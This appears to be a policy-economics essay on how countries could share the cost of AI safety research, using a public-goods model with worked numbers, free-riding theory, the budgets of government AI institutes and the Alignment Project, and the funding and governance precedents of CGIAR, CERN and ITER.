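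Several of the model's assumptions may fail for states. Firms in the model hurt each other only by taking customers. A method that prevents accidents may take no customers from anyone and can also protect other countries, so joint planning should increase effort on such research even if β is well below one half. The threshold matters more for safety work that also helps to sell a product, such as the dependable models that the Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to build.

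Governments may also care about relative power. The firms in the model maximise their combined profit, but a government that counts a rival's gain as its own loss would not want to maximise their combined gains. The model is therefore a better guide to cooperation among allies than between the United States and China. The two firms are also equally strong, whereas a leading country would contribute more knowledge than it received. Each firm can see how much research the other does and hold it to the plan, which would be difficult with secret work on AI capabilities. Finally, the firms cooperate without meetings or misunderstandings, so the model leaves out the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler found.

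### What would settle the question for AI safety

None of this research measured how long it takes to solve an AI safety problem with or without foreign partners. A common fund could test this by choosing proposals that merit funding and could be carried out by either a national or an international team, then randomly assigning them to three groups with equal budgets. Teams in the first two groups would each work within one country. The first group would see only published research, while the second would receive other teams' results as soon as they had them. Each team in the third group would have members in several countries. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of faster sharing, and comparing the last two would show whether joint teams add anything to it.

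The fund should count the months until an outside institute can reproduce a useful result, such as a deception detector that works on a model its inventors never saw. Citations would be a poor substitute, since a joint paper may collect more of them just because its contributors have more colleagues to cite it. The main difficulty is the small number of projects. If the Alignment Project split its first 60 grants into only two groups of 30, and half the projects in one group succeeded, more than 80 per cent of the other group would have to succeed for the fund to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. Several funds would have to run the same trial, or one would have to repeat it for years.

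Governments can get some evidence sooner from their own policy changes, such as the recent end of the American block on sharing models with the British institute. The institute could compare how quickly it found serious flaws in American models during and after the block, using models from other countries as a control. One institute's record would not prove much, but a large improvement would suggest that safety researchers need access to models more urgently than foreign colleagues.

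## Will countries pay, or wait for others to?

When most of what each partner learns spills over to the other, two partners will do much more research if they plan it together than if they plan separately. But this prediction comes from a model in which both partners keep to the plan, and governments may not. A published safety method is a public good, so each finance minister has a reason to let other countries pay for it.

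### What each country would pay alone

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a group should buy. With bread, each buyer compares the price of one more loaf with its value to them. One more dollar of published research serves every country at once, so its cost should be compared with the sum of what it is worth to all of them. The group should keep adding research until

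MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

A country acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it stops funding research when its marginal benefit (MBᵢ), the value it gets from one more unit, equals the marginal cost of that unit (MC). It therefore stops much earlier than it would if it counted the benefit to every country.

Suppose safety research totals G billion dollars a year and is worth 4 ln G billion dollars to one large country and ln G billion dollars to each of six small ones. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as G grows, so the tenth billion is worth less than the second. One more dollar of research is worth 4/G dollars to the large country and 1/G dollars to each small one.

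Acting alone, the large country spends until 4/G = 1, so G is 4. Another dollar is then worth only 25 cents to each small country, so none of the six pays anything. For all seven together, another dollar is worth 4/G + 6/G = 10/G, so the efficient total is 10. Stopping at 4 costs the group about $3.2 billion a year in benefits, after subtracting the extra $6 billion it would have had to spend.

A generous government cannot close this gap by itself. If one small country gives 1, the large country still wants a total of 4, so it cuts its own spending to 3. The total stays at 4, and the gift has in effect gone to the large country's taxpayers. Real budgets don't adjust this exactly, but a finance ministry is still tempted to cut its spending whenever it learns that someone else has offered to pay.

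Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained this pattern in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and tested it on NATO. Allies deter an attack together, so a small ally enjoys much of the protection that a large one buys. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected larger members to spend a larger share of their national income on defence, and the figures for 1964 broadly fit. The United States spent about 9 per cent and Luxembourg less than 2 per cent. Portugal spent far more than its size would suggest, but it had its own reason to pay because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. Some small countries that pay for AI safety may also have reasons of their own.

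### A deal that everyone would sign

The small countries would refuse a deal that funded 10 and divided the cost in proportion to benefit, with the large country paying 4 and each small one paying 1. Raising the total from 4 to 10 is worth ln 10 − ln 4, or about 0.92, to each small country, which is less than the 1 it would pay. The deal would make small countries help pay for the first 4, which they already get for nothing.

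Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that allies should share the cost of each additional unit instead. In the example, the large country would still pay for the first 4, then 40 cents of each further dollar, while each small country would pay 10 cents. In total, the large country would pay 6.4 and each small country 0.6, and all seven would do better than without a deal. They would also agree on the size of the budget. A small country paying 10 cents of each dollar would want more research until 1/G = 0.10, which gives G = 10, and the large country, paying 40 cents, would want the same amount.

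The large country would pay 64 per cent of the cost for 40 per cent of the benefit, which its voters may find unfair. Those voters would have less reason to complain if their country's companies had created most of the danger. In practice, nobody can observe how much a country values safety research, so small countries can cut their bills by claiming to care less than they do, and the large country can claim that it would never have paid the first 4 alone.

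### Why members would leave

Even when a deal benefits everyone, each small country can gain by leaving. If one leaves and the rest choose a new budget, their combined marginal benefit is 9/G, so they fund 9. The country that left still benefits from the published results, which are worth ln 9, or about 2.20, to it. If it stayed, it would get 1.30 after paying a share of 1, or 1.70 after paying a share of 0.6.

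| Arrangement | Total research | Large country pays | Large country's net benefit | Each small country pays | Each small country's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 4 | 4 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Costs proportional to benefit | 10 | 4 | 5.21 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Only the extra cost shared | 10 | 6.4 | 2.81 | 0.6 | 1.70 |
| Extra cost shared, one small country gone | 9 | 6.22 | 2.57 | 0.56 (leaver 0) | 1.64 (leaver 2.20) |

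Lower shares alone can't solve this. A small country would stay voluntarily only if its share was below ln 10 − ln 9, about 0.11. The large country would then have to pay more than 9.3, leaving it worse off than with no deal. By the same test, the largest group that shares alone can hold together is the large country and one small partner, which together would fund only 5.

The members could add a clause that ends the deal if anyone leaves. Research would then fall back to 4 and the country that left would end up with 1.39, so a country paying 0.6 would stay, though one paying 1 would still leave. But the clause works only if the members believe it would be enforced. The table shows that once a country has left, each of the others does better by carrying on with a budget of 9 than by letting the deal collapse. A government that foresees this can leave without much fear that the deal will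 end.

Parliaments could make the threat more believable by writing into their budgets that money for the fund lapses unless the other members have paid. Conditional pledges, which Brundage proposes for his joint project, use the same idea to get a deal started. They help less years later, when an expensive laboratory is running and nobody wants to close it over one member's late payments.

The other remedy is to keep the results from countries that don't pay. A small country that had to do all its own research would spend 1 and get a benefit of ln 1, which is zero, leaving it with a net benefit of −1. It would therefore pay even a full share of 1 to stay in the club. This makes exclusion a powerful threat, but carrying it out gives up the benefit of a public good. The excluded country loses about 3.2 compared with free access, and the members save nothing, because sharing a finding with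 one more country costs nothing. The excluded country's developers would also go without the safety method, and an accident there could hurt the members. This calculation also overstates the threat, because an excluded country would still benefit from the lower risk that comes from safer models elsewhere.

A fund could publish its findings and reserve other benefits for its members, such as computing time, staff posts and a vote on what to study. Computing time used by one country is unavailable to others, so excluding outsiders wastes little. But access to computing time is a weaker incentive to join than access to secret findings, and may matter most to countries that have researchers but few computers.

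### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

The example treats research as a heap to which every country's dollar adds equally. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, distinguishes several kinds of global public good in *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reproduced his classification and applied it to AI. Three of the kinds differ in how the countries' efforts, g₁ to gₙ, combine:

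- **Total effort:** the supply is g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Limiting climate change is an example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.
- **Single best effort:** the supply is the largest g. If one country deflects an asteroid, nobody else needs to.
- **Weakest link:** the supply is the smallest g. A disease can return from the last country where it survives.

Finding a safety method resembles a single-best-effort problem, since the world needs only one team to invent a reliable deception detector. AI Impacts put the technical problem of making superintelligence safe in this category, and expected governments to seriously try to solve it if they were not racing one another. It was considering a future in which governments led AI development, whereas companies lead it now.

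Free-riding may do no harm when the outcome depends on the single best effort. If a project costs 3 and is worth 4 to the large country, that country will pay for all of it and the others will benefit. But if the project costs 5, no country will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 10 to the seven together. Research also differs from asteroid defence because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed. Until one does, each additional attempt raises the chance of success, so the result depends partly on total effort and the worked example still applies.

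Getting every developer to use the method is closer to a weakest-link problem. In the earlier example, five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a new method cuts this to 0.2 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent if nobody uses the method and 1 per cent if all five do. If four use it, the chance is 2.8 per cent, most of it from the fifth developer. The comparison with a weakest link is not exact, because the four still make the world much safer.

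Rich countries have often paid for vaccination in poor ones, because their own people remain at risk until the disease is gone everywhere. The least careful AI developer, however, may be a wealthy company that knows about a safety method but thinks it too slow or too expensive. According to Barrett's table, as reproduced by AI Impacts, agreements on a single best effort are not normally hard to enforce, but agreements on weakest-link goods usually are. A research fund can still help by making safety methods cheaper to use. Few companies will voluntarily adopt a detector that makes a model 30 per cent more expensive to run, so research that cuts the figure to 1 per cent could do more for safety than a slightly better detector.

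### Where the public-good label fits

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the economists' term "global public good" fits AI safety. Its sixteen authors, from institutions in China, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, distinguish the benefit everyone wants, safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools for achieving it.

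The term "public good" fits the benefit of safety research well, and also much of the knowledge the research produces. Patents and secrecy can delay the spread of a new technique, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to influence practice across the field eventually. The same goes for incident-response procedures.

The label "public good" doesn't fit research money, skilled people or computing power. A poor country may be free to copy a testing procedure but have nobody who can carry it out. The label also fits dual-use methods poorly. Blomquist and colleagues count much alignment and reliability research as dual-use, but they think monitoring tools, tests and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from AI capabilities.

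They apply Barrett's types somewhat differently from the account above. They treat joint work on safety assessment standards as a total effort, because developers can move to places that have not adopted them. They agree that fundamental advances, such as ways to prove how a system will behave, are single best efforts. Their weakest link is basic safety capacity and monitoring in every country where people develop or use AI, so they pay more attention to the skills governments lack than Barrett's vaccination example might suggest.

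Blomquist and colleagues see political risks in using the label even where it is accurate. A few companies and governments create most of the danger and have the most power to reduce it, and calling safety a shared task may make them less accountable. Companies might spend less on safety if everyone expected them to give the results away. Poorer countries might suspect that safety requirements will delay their access to AI. Governments faced a similar dispute over climate change and agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries must act but rich ones must do more. In the worked example, sharing only the additional cost follows that principle because the large country still pays for what it would have bought anyway.

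A big power may also supply a public good out of self-interest. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for members that gain enough from a good to pay for it regardless of what others do. The large country in the example fits this description, and a government that behaved this way would fund AI safety research generously without a treaty.

### What governments spend on their institutes

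The United States is the obvious candidate to pay, with the world's largest economy and many of its leading AI companies. Its government institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spent more than forty times as much relative to national income.

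This is the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO. American companies also benefit, because British taxpayers are paying to find flaws in their products. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so some of what CAISI learns no longer reaches anyone abroad.

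Both governments are moving towards larger budgets. In October 2026 Britain promised its institute an additional £120 million (about $160 million), but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The Budget that followed included this money and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). The pledge followed months of growing alarm over security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

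In the United States, a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June to give CAISI $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not yet be sure of the need. In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that an AI bill Obernolte had co-written would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Republicans hope the House will pass that bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. CAISI will get the increase only if Congress appropriates the money.

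Most of this money pays for testing by a country's own staff, and the government doesn't have to share what it learns. Its officials find out what the newest models can do and can warn the country's banks and power companies first. Britain may therefore spend more than its share of the global benefit would justify, much as Portugal did in NATO for its own reasons. Institute budgets also leave out the safety research that companies fund, most of which would be counted as American. The budgets are a better measure of how much governments want their own expertise than of how much each country contributes to the world.

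### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a better test of willingness to pay for shared results because it funds researchers elsewhere. It gained £12 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One American company therefore supplied nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27 million total. OpenAI put its grant at $7.5 million.

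The announcements give no sum for any of the British, Canadian or Australian public bodies among the backers, so outsiders can't compare what the three governments paid. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had also agreed to provide computing resources.

Researchers in many more countries applied for the money, with more than 800 applications coming from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At least five of those eight countries therefore had no public body among the backers. One was the United States, where researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford won grants. Transformer noted that the White House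 had called for similar funding a week before the project began.

This looks only slightly like free-riding. The fund chose projects on merit from the start, and a British minister might well want the best American mathematicians to work on the problem whoever employs them. The United States also contributed through its companies and donors. A clearer warning is that the fund left promising work unsupported. It did not fund the other 41 shortlisted proposals, and although some no doubt deserved to fail, it is unlikely that all of them did. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding all 41 would have cost roughly £18 million, less than a sixth of the additional money Britain has since promised its own institute.

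The fund's future is also uncertain. In February the British government promised a second round for that summer. By August the website listed the programme as closed and a similar one in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). No explanation has been published, so we can't conclude that partners refused to pay, but the change shows how easily a voluntary fund can lapse when no member has promised money for more than one round.

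Private donors can match some governments at this scale. In October 2026, the Astralis Foundation was offering around $10 million for work on how countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands could help make advanced AI safe (Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). That equals CAISI's budget for the year.

### Who publishes the research

A count of papers includes work that companies and universities pay for. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counted publications on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. About 40 per cent had an author at an American institution and about 12 per cent had one at a Chinese institution. On this measure the United States does resemble the large country in the example, and CAISI's small budget understates what the whole country contributes.

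The low Chinese figure is hard to explain by size alone, because China publishes more AI research than any other country. Chinese institutions may be relying on American findings. They may also care less about the same dangers, use different terms for them, or do the work without publishing it. The count credits a paper with American and Chinese authors to both countries, and gives trivial papers the same weight as important ones. It shows roughly who does the research, but is a poor guide to who would pay if others did not.

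### Fifty years of shared crop research

Governments have voluntarily funded CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, for more than half a century. It began in 1971 with support from the World Bank, UN agencies, governments and private foundations. Its centres produce a global public good: better varieties of wheat, rice and other crops that plant breeders in any country can use. CGIAR's donors decide how much to give, whereas CERN's members pay by a fixed scale based on national income.

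In *Payoffs to a Half Century of CGIAR Research* (2022), Alston, Pardey and Rao reviewed earlier estimates and concluded that the benefits of the research were about ten times its cost. This suggests that the donors gave too little, but doesn't prove it, because the last dollar may have returned much less than the average. In the worked example, research at the efficient level of 10 is worth about 23 to the seven countries, or 2.3 times its cost, although the last dollar only just pays for itself. An average return of ten times the cost leaves far more room for useful spending, unless the best projects were funded first and the remaining ones are much worse.

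Donors have nevertheless been unreliable. CGIAR's yearly income grew from about $20 million in the early 1970s to more than $1 billion in 2014, then fell by roughly a fifth within a few years. Donors also began funding particular projects instead of giving to the common budget. The World Bank's evaluation *The CGIAR at 31* (2003) found that this restricted funding rose from 36 per cent of the total in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001. Restricted funding lets donors pay for the crops and regions they care about most, but basic work that benefits everyone a little may go unfunded.

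Self-interest explains some of the giving. *Hidden Harvest* (Pardey, Alston and colleagues, 1996) estimated that the United States had gained far more from wheat bred at CGIAR's centre in Mexico than it had paid towards that work, because American farmers grew varieties descended from it. Foreign aid is another motive, since better crops feed poor people and donors can take credit for that. AI safety research lacks this visible result, because when it succeeds, an accident doesn't happen. It is also more likely than wheat breeding to involve rivals, so a fund for AI safety would probably raise less than CGIAR's record suggests.

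### Free-riding or low priority?

A country that spends little on shared safety research may be hoping that others will pay for it, or may not value it much. The two cases call for different remedies. In the worked example, each small country values research at ln G and pays nothing only because someone else pays. Suppose instead that each values it at 0.1 ln G. The efficient total is then 4.6, barely more than the large country would fund alone, so a treaty to share the cost would achieve almost nothing. The small countries might still be wrong about their own interests, but they would have to see evidence of the danger before a treaty could help.

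The American government has probably left its institute's budget at $10 million because the work is a low priority, not because it hopes Britain will fill the gap. Free-riding makes sense for a small country whose contribution hardly changes the total, but in theory the country that benefits most should pay even when nobody else does. If a serious accident would cost the United States $50 billion, the invented figure used earlier, a $10 million budget pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.02 percentage points. The government may doubt that its institute can do even that, or may expect companies to do the work.

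Events since July also fit the view that governments' priorities explain how much they spend. Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason CAISI's work was urgent, and Britain increased its institute's budget later that year. Free-riders would also pay more if they thought the danger had grown, so this doesn't rule out free-riding. But if waiting for others were the main problem, Britain's new money should have made American politicians less willing to pay. Instead, by November they were considering a larger increase than in June.

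Free-riding is more plausible among the dozens of countries whose researchers applied to the Alignment Project but whose governments gave it nothing. But many of those governments also spend little on AI safety at home, where they could keep more of the benefit. A country that funds its own institute well but gives nothing to shared research is more likely to be free-riding than one that funds neither.

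Economists could better distinguish free-riding from lack of interest by studying budget changes that have nothing to do with AI. If Britain cut funding for its AI institute because of a general budget crisis, for example, a free-riding partner should spend more to replace some of the lost research, while a partner with little interest in the research would do nothing. Comparing budgets after an AI accident can't separate the two explanations, because the accident changes every government's view of the danger at once.

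The organisers of a fund could find out faster whether a government values the research by making a conditional offer. Each government would pay a fixed sum, which the fund would return unless enough others agreed to pay as well. In the worked example, a small country that values research at ln G gains 0.92 when the total rises from 4 to 10, so it should agree to pay 0.3 if it believes the deal would fail without it. A country that values research at 0.1 ln G gains only 0.09 and should refuse. A government that values the research might still refuse because it distrusts the other members or dislikes the fund's rules, so the organisers would need to vary the terms before concluding that it did not care.

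## What kept CERN's members paying, and what slowed ITER

CERN's founders made each state's commitment depend on others joining. Their treaty bound no state until at least seven had ratified it, and those states had to account for at least 75 per cent of the planned contributions. CERN now has 25 member states, which pay for its machines through a common budget. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has also kept all seven members since they signed its treaty in 2006. But they pay mostly by making parts of the reactor, and it is due to start operating about eighteen years later than first planned.

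### A treaty that waited for enough members

After the Second World War, the United States had the best particle accelerators, machines that drive particles to very high speeds and smash them into a target or each other so that physicists can study what comes out. Many physicists who had left Europe were there too. No European country could easily afford an accelerator as large as those the Americans were building. Supporters of a joint laboratory also hoped it would bring together scientists whose countries had recently been at war.

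The French physicist Louis de Broglie sent an early appeal to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949, and UNESCO passed a resolution in Florence the next year. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints both texts. In February 1952 European governments agreed on a provisional council to plan the laboratory, and in July 1953 they opened the final treaty for signature.

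The original treaty, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), sets out what each of the twelve founders would pay at first. France and Britain had the largest shares, at 23.84 per cent each, followed by West Germany with 17.70 per cent and Italy with 10.20 per cent. The other eight would each pay between 0.97 and 4.98 per cent.

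If France and Britain had both stayed out, the remaining ten could have reached only 52 per cent, short of the 75 per cent needed for the treaty to come into force. If France alone had stayed out, the other eleven would have had 76.16 per cent, so the treaty could still have come into force without Greece, the smallest payer, but not without any of the others. A country that ratified early risked little, because it would owe nothing under the treaty if too few others followed. Britain ratified within six months, and the treaty came into force on 29 September 1954.

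The founders also limited the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, barred it from any involvement in "work for military requirements", and required it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The ban on military work probably made membership easier for neutral Switzerland and Sweden and for communist Yugoslavia. It also meant that no government had to worry much about which partner would gain most from a discovery. The treaty lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

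An AI laboratory could copy the financial rules in CERN's treaty more easily than the duty to publish, because some findings about AI systems, unlike the discovery of a new particle, could help an attacker.

### How CERN works out each bill

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, ties contributions to national income, averaged over the three latest years with available figures. If member i has an average income of Yᵢ, its share sᵢ is roughly

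sᵢ = Yᵢ / (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ),

and it pays that share of the members' total bill. The Council, in which the member states sit, can adjust a share for special circumstances such as low income per head.

The total bill for 2026 is 1,232.1 million Swiss francs, according to CERN. Britain's share is 15.07 per cent, so it owes

0.1507 × 1,232.1 million ≈ 185.7 million francs,

or less than three francs per resident. If Spain, which pays 7.01 per cent, left and the budget stayed the same, Britain's share would rise to 15.07/0.9299, or about 16.2 per cent. Its bill would go up by 14 million francs. The remaining members could also cut the budget, as the small countries and their large partner did in the free-rider example.

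A formula based on income avoids one of the problems in that example, because a government can pretend to care little about research in order to pay less, but it cannot easily disguise the size of its economy. Members also don't have to argue over their shares again whenever their relative incomes change. Germany's share, for example, fell from 21.13 per cent in 2024 to 20.44 per cent in 2026 as the CERN Council approved new calculations. The drawback is that a country's bill doesn't reflect how many physicists it has or how much it wants the results.

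The treaty also reduces the reward for waiting to join. A country that joins late must make a special payment towards equipment the other members have already bought, and CERN uses the money to lower their bills. The original text also protected the largest countries by capping any member's share of the basic programme's cost at 25 per cent. The 1971 version lets the Council decide whether to have a cap and where to set it.

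CERN's members pay in money, and its management spends it. CERN's engineers can therefore design a machine as a whole, choose who makes each part and move money when something goes wrong. In 2001, CERN found that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its biggest accelerator, would cost much more than planned. It covered the gap by cutting other work, spreading payments over more years and borrowing, without needing a new agreement on which country would pay for which magnet.

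### Votes and contracts

Each member has one vote in CERN's Council, however much it pays. The Council settles many matters by simple majority, but needs two-thirds of the members voting to adopt a budget and two-thirds of all members, now 17 of 25, to approve a new programme. Only admitting a new member and changing the treaty require every member's consent. A country loses its vote if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless the other members accept that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

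CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows one safeguard against small countries outvoting the ones that pay most. To recommend the report to the Council, the Finance Committee needed a majority of the members voting that also represented at least 51 per cent of contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58 per cent, so the other 21 members cannot win such a vote if all four oppose them. The Council still decides by counting countries.

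Governments also want their companies to get some of the money back. The expectation that a country's firms will receive contracts in proportion to its payments is known as fair return, or *juste retour*. CERN measures it with a return coefficient, which CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines as

country's share of the value of supply contracts / country's share of the budget.

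If British firms won 12 per cent of the contracts by value, for example, Britain's coefficient would be 12/15.07, or 0.80. CERN calls a member "poorly balanced" when its coefficient is below 1. CERN goes by where the goods are made, so a British office that resold Chinese pumps would not improve Britain's coefficient.

Firms from poorly balanced countries get an advantage in bidding. When a firm from a well-balanced country offers the lowest price, CERN can let a firm from a poorly balanced one match it, if that firm's original bid was no more than 20 per cent higher. CERN still pays the lowest price. Some firms may bid less competitively if a rival can take the contract by matching their offer, but this is a modest drawback compared with promising every country a part of the machine in advance.

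Procurement contracts help to explain why members pay for results that anyone can read. A non-member would get the physics for free, but it would have no vote, and its companies and scientists would have fewer opportunities at the laboratory. CERN (2026) counts procurement and innovation among the main ways its work benefits society, citing a study of the past 25 years. CERN has an interest in that conclusion, but governments that favour membership make a similar case to their taxpayers.

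### Members who left or wanted to pay less

Leaving CERN is fairly easy. Any member can give notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year, although a commitment to a particular programme can last longer. The founders had allowed an even faster exit, since for most of the year a member could give notice and leave by December.

Yugoslavia and Spain both left CERN to save money. Yugoslavia left in 1961. Spain joined that year, left in 1969 and returned in 1983, when it had a stronger scientific community and a government keen to work with the rest of Europe. It is now the fifth-largest contributor. CERN survived both departures because neither country paid much of the budget at the time. Losing Britain would have been far more serious.

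Britain twice came close to reducing its role in CERN. In 1968 it refused to help pay for a new accelerator, but it joined the project two years later, after engineers found a cheaper way to build it beside the existing laboratory. Under the 1971 treaty, a government can stay in CERN without paying for a machine it dislikes, provided it takes part in at least one basic programme.

In 1985 a British committee under the biochemist John Kendrew recommended that Britain stay in CERN but aim to cut its spending on particle physics by about a quarter. Other sciences needed money, and members owe their contributions in Swiss francs, so a fall in the pound raises Britain's bill. CERN commissioned an outside review of its efficiency, and Britain stayed. The threat to leave gave CERN a reason to control its costs, so letting members leave easily can make a shared project more careful with money, though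 it can also endanger the project.

CERN sought help from non-member countries to finish the LHC. In 1994 the Council approved the machine but planned to build it in two stages unless they contributed. Japan promised money in 1995, and Canada, India and Russia also contributed. The United States followed in 1997 with $531 million for the accelerator and its detectors. By then the Council had agreed to build the LHC in one stage and to cut members' contributions, a reduction Germany in particular wanted.

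Much of this outside help came as equipment, so CERN has also used in-kind contributions, which are payments in equipment, staff or computing instead of cash. The LHC's large detectors also combine parts from universities and institutes around the world. Contributed parts did not always work at first. In 2007 an American-built magnet assembly failed a pressure test in the tunnel, and engineers had to repair it and others like it. But CERN controlled the accelerator's overall design and had its own budget for the main components.

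After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status, and it let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutions. Several member states criticised CERN for keeping its agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow. The LHC could run without Russia because Russia was not a member and CERN could find other people to maintain the equipment.

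### One reactor, seven agencies

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release much more heat than is put in. Powerful magnets will hold an extremely hot hydrogen gas, called a plasma, inside a doughnut-shaped steel vessel, a design known as a tokamak. The goal is to produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds at a time.

ITER grew out of a 1985 summit in Geneva between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Scientific American's *The Problems with ITER and the Fading Dream of Fusion Energy*. The Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan then spent years on a design. Congress, worried about the cost, took the United States out in 1998, and the remaining partners settled on a smaller machine at about half the price. The United States rejoined in 2003, the same year China and South Korea joined, and India followed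 in 2005. Much of the design therefore predated the final partnership.

As host, Europe pays about 45.6 per cent of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The central ITER Organization receives little of this as money. Each member's domestic agency orders that member's share of the parts, mainly from its own industry, and sends them to France.

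The arrangement gives members an extreme form of fair return. A government can tell voters that most of its contribution will pay for jobs at home, and its companies learn skills they may later sell to builders of commercial reactors. The arrangement also partly protects members from one another's mistakes. If a magnet Japan promised costs twice as much as expected, Japan pays the difference.

Delay is harder to contain. Suppose each of the seven agencies has an independent 90 per cent chance of delivering a needed part on time. All seven parts will arrive on time with a probability of only

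0.9⁷ ≈ 48 per cent.

When a part is late, ITER's managers have to negotiate with the agency supplying it, which they did not appoint and whose government sits on the council above them. A single buyer would also have to wait for its slowest supplier, but it could move money to the late part or give the work to someone else.

An early plan for ITER's vacuum vessel, for example, assigned seven of the vessel's nine sectors to Europe and two to South Korea, according to *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*.

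The two makers used different manufacturing methods and allowed different margins of error, and each had to build its own test pieces. A change to one sector could require changes to neighbouring parts, which led to long discussions between the central organisation, the agencies and their suppliers. By the time of that account, this had cost tens of millions of euros.

South Korea eventually made four sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel and Europe made five. The last one reached the site in October 2026, after sixteen years of work, according to Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). The European agency said South Korea's experience had helped its own team, so dividing the work brought some shared learning as well as duplicated effort.

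ITER's members have divided the work on even small components. The reactor needs 54 cassettes to line the bottom of the vessel, where the heat is most intense. Japan makes the outer targets for each cassette, Europe makes the inner targets and the body, and Russia makes the dome (Barabaschi, 2025, *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*). A group in China assembles the cassettes and ships them to France. Russia is much harder to remove from ITER than from CERN, because the other members would have to replace parts that Russian factories are already making.

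The magnets are a better example of the benefits of sharing the work. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, reports that the world made only about 15 tonnes a year of one superconducting wire the magnets required, while ITER needed several hundred tonnes. Nine suppliers in six member countries raised production to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. One company might have struggled to expand so quickly. Making all the magnets still took about 17 years.

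### Later and more expensive

In 2006 the partners expected to finish ITER in 2016. That date had slipped to 2018 and then 2020 by the time the journal Science (2014) reported on the project. A new plan in 2016 aimed for a first plasma in 2025, and ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) sets out the schedule that replaced it:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
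| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large-scale fusion | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay in the first row overstates the change between these two plans, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value and the later milestones moved by only three or four years. ITER is still very late compared with the hopes of 2006.

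ITER's cost has no reliable total, because each member works out the cost of its parts in its own currency and prices. The project keeps its accounts in a virtual currency, the ITER unit of account. The partners originally expected to spend €5 billion, according to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*, and Science put the figure at no less than €16 billion in 2014. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reported that the 2024 delay will add €5 billion.

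In 2005 the United States expected to contribute $1.122 billion to ITER and finish in 2013. By 2014 the estimate was $3.915 billion, with completion in 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. American officials knew they owed 9.1 per cent of the machine, but not how many dollars that would take. GAO, the congressional audit office, pointed out that they could not set a firm budget partly because their work depended on an unreliable international schedule.

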